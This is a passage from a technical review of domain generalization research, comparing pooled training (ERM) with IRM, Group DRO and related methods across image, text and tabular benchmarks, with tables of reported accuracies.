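Choosing between trained networks is also a problem with pooled training. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on three of the DomainBed datasets for *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). Accuracy on held-back data from the training environments was a useful guide to accuracy in a new environment, but networks with the same validation accuracy still differed considerably there. The error bound that motivates feature matching was a poor predictor of which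 networks would do well. Some networks generalised well even though a classifier could easily tell from their features whether an image came from a training environment or the new one. This makes it less surprising that methods that remove such differences gained so little.

### Limits of the comparison

Many of the thirteen alternatives become ERM when a penalty weight is zero, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this is why most of them could match it. A tie may therefore mean only that the selection rule chose a run with a penalty weight close to zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that nobody can prove a general claim such as "this algorithm does not outperform ERM", because the result always depends on the networks, the datasets and the range of settings.

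They also question the datasets. In several, a network must recognise cartoons or sketches after training on other styles of picture, but they note that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply collect and label a few. Nobody knows what accuracy is achievable on such tasks, so ERM's score might be close to the limit or, in their words, "simply as poor as every other alternative." They suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more useful tests.

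In the first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that of their seven datasets, only Colored MNIST changes the relation between image and label between environments. In the other six, the environments probably differ only in what the images look like. This is roughly covariate shift, under which Ahuja and colleagues predicted that ERM and IRM would perform equally well.

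Koh, Sagawa and colleagues built *WILDS* (2021) from shifts that occur in real data, such as those between hospitals, cameras and regions of the world, so the objection about cartoons doesn't apply. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koh and colleagues still found no consistent advantage for IRM or the other methods they tried over standard training. Their tests included language tasks as well as images.

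### A stronger baseline

DomainBed's ERM was not as good as pooled training can be. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, found that its fixed number of training steps often ended training before the networks had converged. They kept the ERM objective and changed the way of training:

1. Start from a ResNet-50 whose pretraining used AugMix, a technique that blends several distorted versions of each image.
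2. Train only the new last layer for the first 500 steps, so that its random initial weights don't damage the pretrained features.
3. Use held-back data to find out how long accuracy keeps improving. Then train again for that long on all the data, including the part held back before.
4. From step 600 onwards, keep a running average of the network's weights, and use this average as the final network.

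Teterwak and colleagues report that ERM++ improved on standard ERM by over 5% across five DomainBed datasets. It was about 1% better than MIRO and DiWA, the two strongest earlier methods they compared it with. Neither relies on comparing environments. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, and DiWA averages weights from 20 to 60 separate training runs. Adding the ERM++ techniques improved both methods, but the improved DiWA didn't outperform ERM++.

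DomainBed's rankings are therefore out of date as a guide to the best available accuracy. The table shows the average over the same five datasets for some of the earlier methods that Teterwak and colleagues list. SWAD averages a network's weights over part of a single training run.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| IRM | 61.6% |
| ERM | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 64.5% |
| ERM with SWAD | 66.9% |
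| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3% |

Averaging the weights raised ERM's accuracy by 2.7 points. Matching features between environments with CORAL added only 0.3 points without weight averaging and 0.4 points with it. Because the gain is about the same in both cases, feature matching doesn't seem to be making up for a weak baseline, but it helps much less than better training on the pooled data.

Teterwak and colleagues also trained a separate expert on each environment and averaged the experts' weights. This did no better than averaging weights within one pooled run. They then compared four sets of pretrained weights for the same network, with ImageNet accuracies from 76.1% to 80.7%. The set with the highest accuracy was not the best starting point, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had suspected that a pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy largely determines how well it does in new environments.

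The ERM in these comparisons uses source labels, so it isn't strictly pooled training. As Teterwak and colleagues point out, DomainBed oversamples small environments to give every environment equal weight. The results support training one network on all sources with a plain loss, but they don't show that an engineer should discard the source labels, which were also needed to measure accuracy on a held-out source.

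### Inference between sentences

Text has well-documented shortcuts, so it is a better place to look for an advantage of IRM. In *natural language inference*, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators who write a contradicting sentence often use a negation, so a network can guess "contradiction" from the word "not" without comparing the sentences. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on this task, starting with an artificial problem and moving in steps to natural data.

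In the artificial problem, where the "sentences" were strings of letters, the results matched the theory. With the shortcut reversed, IRM scored 100% and ERM 0%. Dranker and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a standard dataset of sentence pairs. They put one of three artificial markers in front of the second sentence of each pair. The marker agreed with the label for 70% of the pairs in one training environment and 90% in the other. The last row of the table shows results for a network that never saw markers in training.

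| Training | Marker agrees in 80% of test pairs | In 33% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| ERM on data without markers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost. But ERM lost much less than in the artificial problem, because BERT can classify about 90% of the pairs from their content, while the marker is right for only 80%. Dranker and colleagues had to add label noise to the artificial problem to make its shortcut the better predictor, and Colored MNIST also has label noise for this reason. When the stable signal is stronger than the shortcut, pooled training relies less on the shortcut, and IRM has less to correct.

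The strength of a naturally occurring shortcut can't be set by inserting a marker, so Dranker and colleagues trained a second model on the shortcut alone, for example by showing it only the second sentence of each pair. They sorted the examples by whether this model's prediction was right, wrong or low in confidence, and built environments by mixing the three kinds in different proportions. IRM did better than ERM when they changed the link between shortcut and label, but the gain was small and the results varied a lot between random seeds.

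Training set size, *bias strength* and *bias prevalence* all influenced the outcome. Bias strength is how often the shortcut points to the right label when it is present, and bias prevalence is the share of examples that contain it. If 500 of 1,000 pairs contain a cue and the cue is right for 450 of them, the prevalence is 50% and the strength 90%. IRM tended to do better than ERM when all three were high. If the shortcut was weak or rare, or the dataset small, IRM became less stable and ERM did better. Earlier work had ignored prevalence, perhaps because every digit in Colored MNIST has a colour.

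### Several shortcuts in text classification

Grunenwald and colleagues obtained much larger gains for IRM. They planted shortcuts in three text datasets: book reviews labelled as helpful or not, news articles labelled by topic, and film plots labelled as thriller or romance. In one version, they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", that depended on the label. In another, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word (confounding). In the third, they didn't insert a word and instead kept mostly examples that fitted a pattern, such as positive reviews that were helpful (selection). They made the shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other, then reversed it at test time.

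| Shortcut and dataset | ERM, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | ERM, reversed shortcut | IRM, reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word depends on label, reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Word depends on label, news | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Word depends on label, films | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding, reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding, news | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
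| Confounding, films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection, reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection, news | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection, films | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher than ERM in all nine cases when the shortcut was reversed, but 2 to 12 points lower in all nine on data like the training data. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between environments was often enough for IRM to improve on ERM, and larger differences helped more.

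The conditions favoured IRM. Each experiment had one designated shortcut and two environments built to expose it. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model, so it couldn't memorise the training set as a large network can. They note that their results may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed data, which amounts to test-domain validation. This probably matters little for the label-dependent and selection shortcuts, because IRM with the chosen weight beat ERM in 23 of 24 combinations of dataset, shortcut and label noise. The confounding results are less secure. In the experiments for choosing the weight, ERM did better than IRM under confounding for every dataset, noise level and weight, and they don't explain why IRM did better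 in the main experiments.

IRM lost to ERM in only one of the 24 combinations, which fits what Dranker and colleagues found. The loss was on the news articles with a label-dependent word and no wrong labels, where ERM scored 80.7% on the reversed data and IRM 73.3%. When Grunenwald and colleagues changed a quarter of the training labels at random, ERM's score fell to 30.9% and IRM's rose to 80.5%. The inserted word still matched the training labels as often as before, but the article's topic matched them less often, so the word became the better predictor in training. IRM's large gains therefore depend partly on noise that the experimenters added.

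Grunenwald and colleagues tested a natural correlation with *Bias in Bios*, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with profession and gender. The task was to distinguish a typically male profession from a typically female one, such as physician from nurse. Gender matched the stereotype for 99% of the people in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised the average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where the text offers fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing. The correlation was real, but the researchers set its strength by resampling the biographies, and here too they changed a quarter of the training labels.

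The advantage almost disappeared when the shortcut was weaker. In 5% of the training film reviews, actors' names were replaced so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. On a test set that mixed unchanged reviews with reviews containing helpful or misleading names, ERM scored 73.9% and IRM scored 74.5% with a penalty weight of 10. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered the overall score to 70.4%. It also overcorrected, since positive reviews became easier to classify when they mentioned Adam Sandler.

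The useful penalty weight therefore differed widely between tasks. Grunenwald and colleagues used 100 for the planted shortcuts and 1,000 for the biographies, while 10 gave the best overall accuracy for the actors' names. Engineers can't find the right weight through training-domain validation, which uses data from the training environments. ERM was more accurate on such data in all nine planted cases, so an engineer using this method would have chosen pooled training in each one.

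## Do stable features predict better in new conditions?

In the experiments with planted text shortcuts, IRM lowered accuracy on familiar data every time and raised it when the shortcut reversed. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often useful patterns become harmful when real conditions change. If this happens often, the models that are most accurate on familiar data should tend to do badly in new conditions.

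### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such a pattern and mostly found the opposite. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They measured each model's *in-distribution accuracy*, on held-back data from the training distribution, and its OOD accuracy, on a shifted test set. They plotted the two against each other on a *probit* scale, which stretches the ends of the 0–100% range. For most shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

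| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later reproduction of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes in ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

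The models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but the drop was predictable. On CIFAR-10, longer training, more training data and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

This pattern favours pooled training. ERM trains directly for in-distribution accuracy, so if the line holds, raising the pooled model's in-distribution accuracy also raises its accuracy in new conditions. Engineers can then choose between runs by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, the rule that failed on Colored MNIST. A penalty that lowers in-distribution accuracy has to lift the model well above the line just to match the pooled model's OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues are more cautious, and say it is unclear whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the only or best way to raise OOD accuracy.

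They also offer a theory of why the line appears. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with noise of size $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and pushes the class means by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

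$$\left|\,\mathrm{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data drops to about 82%. The right-hand side is small when $d$ is large because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. But when a spurious correlation breaks, the features that change are the ones a shortcut-following classifier relies on. The theorem's assumptions exclude that case, and Miller and colleagues note that the line can fail if someone who knows the models picks the direction.

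The linear relation also failed in some of their experiments. The most striking case was Camelyon17, where a network has to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital it has not seen. Among networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not. For CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

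### How the choice of models can hide a shortcut

A line shows how accuracy varies across the models in the plot, so it depends on how those models differ. Suppose an animal's shape and its background each have mean 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance 1, and the background's link to the label reverses in the test. A linear classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of $b$. It also puts a total weight of $c$ on irrelevant details, which a poorly trained model would do more. On the probit scale its two accuracies are

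$$\frac{1+b}{\sqrt{1+b^2+c^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-b}{\sqrt{1+b^2+c^2}}.$$

| Weight on background, $b$ | Weight on irrelevant details, $c$ | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 91% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 74% | 59% |

The three models with $b=0.5$ differ only in quality, and their in-distribution and OOD accuracies rise together along an exact line. The three models with $c=0$ differ only in how much they use the background, and those with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Many networks trained by the same recipe would probably show the first pattern, since they would share much the same shortcut. Discarding the models with lower in-distribution accuracy would remove the model that ignores the background.

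Real datasets can behave this way too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Teney and colleagues used a more diverse selection of models in 2023 and found relations other than a strong positive one on a fraction of real-world datasets. So nobody can assume the line will hold on a new dataset, although this finding doesn't show that the line is usually an illusion.

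Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and *nuisance features*, which carry no useful signal, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. For a linear classifier, they proved a lower bound on the OOD error that depends on the noise and the nuisance features. Plausibly, a model can fit wrong labels only by using accidental details, which does little harm until those details change. This fits the text experiments, where IRM's lead over ERM depended partly on added label noise.

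### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Accuracy on the line can be evidence against the benchmarks instead of against invariance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a test set doesn't contain the kind of shift it is supposed to test if models that do better on familiar data also do better on it. If the spurious correlations a model has learned did harm there, gains on familiar data would not carry over. When ERM and its rivals nearly tie on such a test, as they do on DomainBed, the result is little evidence of which method would resist a harmful shortcut.

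They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition: outside the training distribution, the non-causal correlations must reverse, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

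In the cow-and-camel example, a classifier that uses shape alone does better only when the background's link to the animal changes substantially. On familiar pictures it is right 84% of the time, against 92% for the pooled classifier, which weights shape and background equally. If the background's mean falls from 1 to 0.5, the pooled classifier still leads, by 86% to 84%. It falls behind only when the mean drops below about 0.41, or when the mean stays at 1 and the variance rises above 3. Its accuracy is 76% if the link vanishes and 50% if the link reverses. Models that use spurious correlations will therefore score better on a benchmark where those correlations weaken only a little.

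Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading OOD datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line, and so failed their criterion. The satellite and camera-trap tests of Miller and colleagues also fail it, though accuracy in the old and new conditions is less tightly correlated for camera-trap networks trained from scratch. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change the conditions without an experimenter planting a shortcut.

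However, if the line holds under most shifts that researchers have collected from the world, harmful reversals may be uncommon and ERM may deserve its good scores. Choosing benchmarks because the line breaks there makes them better for comparing remedies, but worse for estimating how often anyone needs one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* reports that Salaudeen's case is about some critical situations in which models need to be more robust. Rare failures matter more in those situations.

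Harmful shifts may also hide inside a test set that looks harmless as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for them with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the usual training data, and record which OOD examples each one gets right.
2. Fix the size of the subset. Use gradient descent to find the examples on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
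3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the examples.

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
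| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new camera-trap location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the selected 77%. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the middle of the chest). At the new camera-trap location, the selected examples included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the examples left out looked like the training data, such as bobcats in the centre of a daylight picture.

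Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets made of the most frequently misclassified examples had a weak one, so the search had found something other than random variation or general difficulty. But a correlation measures how consistently two accuracies move in opposite directions, not how far they move. The result would look the same if, as models improved, accuracy fell only slightly on most of the X-rays and rose a lot on the remaining 23%. Wrong labels could also contribute, since a better model will more consistently disagree with them. The search also requires labels for the OOD examples, so an engineer can't use it to find the vulnerable patients before deployment.

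Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks built to contain spurious correlations disagree substantially, and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. They set out three requirements for a meaningful benchmark and concluded that some benchmarks fail to measure a method's performance, while several methods are not robust enough for widespread use. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. That is sensible, but it requires some idea of which correlation will stop holding, as did the successful partitions of the question-answering data.

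### Causes against all available features

Image benchmarks leave it unclear which features a network uses. In a table of data about people, each feature has a name, so researchers can test the causal advice directly. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and then sorted the features of each task by these rules:

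- A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the label, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The *arguably causal* set is wider. It adds features that influence the label but may also be influenced by it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, with no good argument for the reverse.

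One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with the environments defined by race. Nastl and Hardt classed education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They classed obesity, diet and exercise as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. The anti-causal features included high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease.

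The researchers trained many kinds of model on each set of features, from tree ensembles to neural networks, with 50 rounds of tuning per method. They selected models by their performance on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features were the most accurate in both familiar and new environments. Models that used the wider causal set did at least as well as those that used the narrow one, within the margin of error.

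Accuracy dropped at least as much from familiar to new environments with causal features as with the full set. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. IRM and V-REx need at least two training environments, so they could run on only eight tasks. On those, they typically did about as well as standard models restricted to one of the two causal sets. Invariant causal prediction found no features that improved on the arguably causal ones.

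Some of these wins are small. On the diabetes task, accuracies in the new environment differed by only about a percentage point. But a win on all sixteen tasks is hard to attribute to chance, and fourteen of the tasks came from a benchmark by other researchers, who had no obvious reason to choose tasks that would count against the causal view. The other two came from earlier work that Hardt had co-written.

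One reply is that the causal labels are uncertain. Nastl and Hardt call their sets of causal features approximations, limited to the features in the data, and acknowledge that hidden factors may influence both the features and the label. Moving any single feature to another category didn't change their findings, but that check can't account for causes nobody measured. In two intensive-care tasks they classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and those 5 probably don't include everything that determines whether a patient survives.

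Another reply is that the shifts were too mild. The guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, as in the earlier example with one cause and one effect of the label, causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift. They say their results don't contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions seldom hold for data of this kind. They think the burden of proof is now on those who propose causal methods to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

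Both replies seem right, but they defend the theory by limiting where it applies. An engineer with a table of patient records also has an incomplete set of causes and usually expects a moderate shift. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that stable features predict better, because an effect of the label may also be a stable predictor, such as high blood pressure when the label is diabetes.

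### Using unstable features while they work

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain such results by the causes that nobody observed. Let $C$ be the observed causes of a label and $U$ the unobserved ones. Then

$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\, P_e(U \mid C)\, dU.$$

The first factor under the integral is the mechanism, which stays the same across environments, but the second can change with the environment $e$. The relation between the label and its observed causes can therefore change too. A feature that isn't a cause of the label may help predict it by acting as a proxy for $U$, as a laboratory value can for a hidden bodily state.

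Their running example has an unobserved cause $C_1$, an observed cause $C_2$ and a stand-in, or *proxy*, $X$:

$$Y \leftarrow C_1 + C_2 + \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad X \leftarrow C_1 - C_2 + \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ also have mean 0 and variance 1. Using the observed cause alone, the best prediction is $\hat Y = C_2$. But $X + C_2$ is equal to $C_1$ plus noise, so half of that sum is the best guess at the missing cause, and $\hat Y = C_2 + \tfrac12(X + C_2)$ does better. The table gives the mean squared error of these two rules, with weights fitted before any shift.

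| Change in the new environment | Observed cause only | Cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 added to $C_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 added to $X$ | 2 | 5.5 |

The rule that uses only a genuine cause predicts far worse than the rule that uses the proxy when the hidden cause shifts, but better when something disturbs the proxy, so no fixed choice of features is best for every shift.

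Zuo and Wang propose choosing a feature set separately for each new environment, using its unlabeled data. They fit one predictor per feature set to the pooled training data. They then use the separate training environments to learn how to tell which set is best from summaries of the features, such as variances and correlations. In a new environment, they compute the same summaries and use them to pick a set. In the running example, noise in $C_2$ and noise in $X$ both raise the variance of $X$ from 3 to 19, but only noise in $X$ is a reason to drop the proxy. The correlation between $X$ and $C_2$ distinguishes the two cases, because it moves from −0.58 to −0.95 with noise in $C_2$ and to −0.23 with noise in $X$.

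The method uses pooled data for some steps and separate data for others, much as the faster version of invariant causal prediction does. In simulations and two applications, the method predicted better than fixed sets of features, including causal and invariant ones, but the gains on census income data were small.

The method can learn when to drop the proxy only if something has already disturbed the proxy in some training environments. Zuo and Wang also prove that unlabelled data are sometimes insufficient for deciding whether to use the proxy. For example, the observed features look the same whether the mean of $X$ rises by 4 because people measure it differently or the mean of $C_1$ rises by 4. Using the proxy raises the error from 2 to 5.5 in the first case and lowers it from 18 to 5.5 in the second.

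A model can also adapt by relearning how to use the unstable features in a new environment. Zuo and Wang describe a 2023 method by Eastwood and colleagues that does this by using predictions from the stable features as stand-in labels (*pseudo-labels*).

A calculation with Colored MNIST shows how this can work. Suppose a perfect reader of digits labels the test images, and 75% of its labels are right. Colour agrees with the true label for a share $p$ of the images, and the two make their errors independently. Colour will then agree with the pseudo-labels for a share of

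$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p.$$

In the test environment this comes to 30%, which gives $p=0.1$ without any true labels. A classifier that then reverses its reading of colour is right 90% of the time instead of 75%. The gain depends on the errors being independent, which Colored MNIST ensures by design, and on having a batch of new images before making any predictions. It also depends on having a good stable predictor, but in the tables that Nastl and Hardt studied, neither experts nor algorithms found a set of features that held up better than the full set.

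## Where can a useful partition come from?

Every method that compares environments depends on how someone divided the data. In the question-answering experiments, the same penalty raised accuracy when Teney and colleagues sorted the questions by type and did nothing when they sorted them at random. A useful partition has to vary the spurious correlation and leave the stable one alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, put both requirements in terms of $H(Y \mid X)$, the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. For stable features $X_v$, a spurious feature $X_s$ and an environment $E$, they amount to

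$$H(Y \mid X_v, E) = H(Y \mid X_v), \qquad H(Y \mid X_s, E) < H(Y \mid X_s).$$

For a partition to be useful, knowing which environment an example came from must improve predictions made from the spurious feature, since otherwise there is no difference between environments to detect. It must not improve predictions made from the stable features.

Colored MNIST shows how easily a partition can fail. In the pooled training data, the digit predicts the correct label for 75% of the images and the colour for 85%. Suppose the digits 5–9 and the colour red both predict label 1. The table gives the share of images with label 1 in each of two environments, for several ways of dividing the pool.

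| Basis of the division | Label 1 among digits 5–9 | Label 1 among red images |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 75% and 75% | 85% and 85% |
| The original environments | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| The label | 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| The colour (red or green) | 94% and 35% | 85%, and no red images |
| Whether the colour fits the label | 75% and 75% | 100% and 0% |

A random split leaves both correlations unchanged, apart from sampling noise, so it gives no information about which one to trust. Splitting on the label makes both look unstable, because the best classifier in each environment ignores the image and always gives the same answer. Splitting on colour, which is an effect of the label here, is worse. The digit's relation to the label then differs between the environments, but nothing contradicts the colour's relation to the label, so a method that selects for stability would keep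 the colour and drop the digit. The last row shows the ideal partition, which has a sharper contrast than the original environments, but building it requires knowing that colour is the problem.

### Known groups

Sometimes people know which correlation is spurious. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds divide the pictures into four groups.

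Group DRO, the method that minimises the worst group's loss, uses these groups during training:

1. Give every group $g$ the same weight $q_g$.
2. Draw a batch of examples and compute each group's average loss $L_g$.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$, and go back to step 2.

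Suppose one of four groups has a loss of 2, the others have a loss of 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the worst group's weight would rise from 25% to 69%. An earlier algorithm picked only the worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that approach unstable and proved that their gradual version converges for convex losses.

These groups break the requirement about stable features, because every example in a group has the same label. IRM would fail with such groups, but Group DRO doesn't depend on a relation that stays the same across them. It only needs a group in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land. The original environments of Colored MNIST contain no such group, since colour usually predicts the label correctly in both, and minimising the larger training risk helped little there.

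The objective alone was not enough for large networks. A network that memorises the 56 pictures has a training loss near zero in every group, so the ERM and Group DRO objectives are both close to their minimum. With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for Group DRO, and on CelebA it was 41.1% for both. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit by stopping early or by penalising large weights far more heavily than usual. Under the heavy penalty, ERM fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds because it sacrificed accuracy on the smallest group to fit the large ones, while Group DRO rose to 84.6%. Group DRO reached 90.5% when they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, to allow for the stronger overfitting of small groups.

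Much simpler methods do nearly as well. One shows the network every group equally often. Another cuts every group to the size of the smallest, as in the earlier experiment on CelebA. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 pictures. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) credit Idrissi and colleagues (2022) with showing how competitive such balancing is. In the 2024 paper's own runs, discarding examples reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% and Group DRO reached 88.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

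Balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels, can also help, as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded CelebA pictures until both hair colours were equally common, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.6%. On Waterbirds, class balancing raised it by only 2.6 points.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, offer an explanation of why balancing groups works. They analysed a small convolutional network on data where a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ fits a share $\alpha$ of the training examples and a stable feature of strength $\beta_c$ fits all of them. The network learns the spurious feature first if

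$$\beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c^3.$$

In Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so a background only 4% stronger than the bird would satisfy this condition. When the groups are balanced, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the left-hand side is zero, so the training examples exert no net pull towards the spurious feature. Deng and colleagues therefore train on a small balanced subset first and then add the remaining data in random portions. They report an average gain of 2.8% in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method, with training up to ten times as fast. Their curriculum orders the data by group, whereas the curricula that did no better than shuffling ordered it by difficulty.

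### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a network with ERM on the pooled data, froze its representation, and retrained only the last layer on a small set with equal groups. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% for this method on Waterbirds. The table shows it beside the other methods, and each row includes ERM's score from the same comparison because that baseline varies a great deal between comparisons.

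| Method | Worst-group accuracy | ERM in the same comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing all groups equally often | 88.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 88.0% | 76.1% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| Discarding examples to balance groups | 86.7% | 76.1% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.3% | 70.8% | Yadav and colleagues |

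ERM's scores differ by more than 12 points, more than the methods differ from one another, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. All of them clearly beat ERM, however.

A new last layer can only reweight features that the representation already contains, so given the last-layer result, the pooled network must have represented the birds well enough to recognise them on any background. It failed because it gave the background too much weight. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, by contrast, networks seemed not to learn the more complicated features at all, but those networks had no earlier training. The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so the useful features may come partly from ImageNet and not from the pooled Waterbirds pictures.

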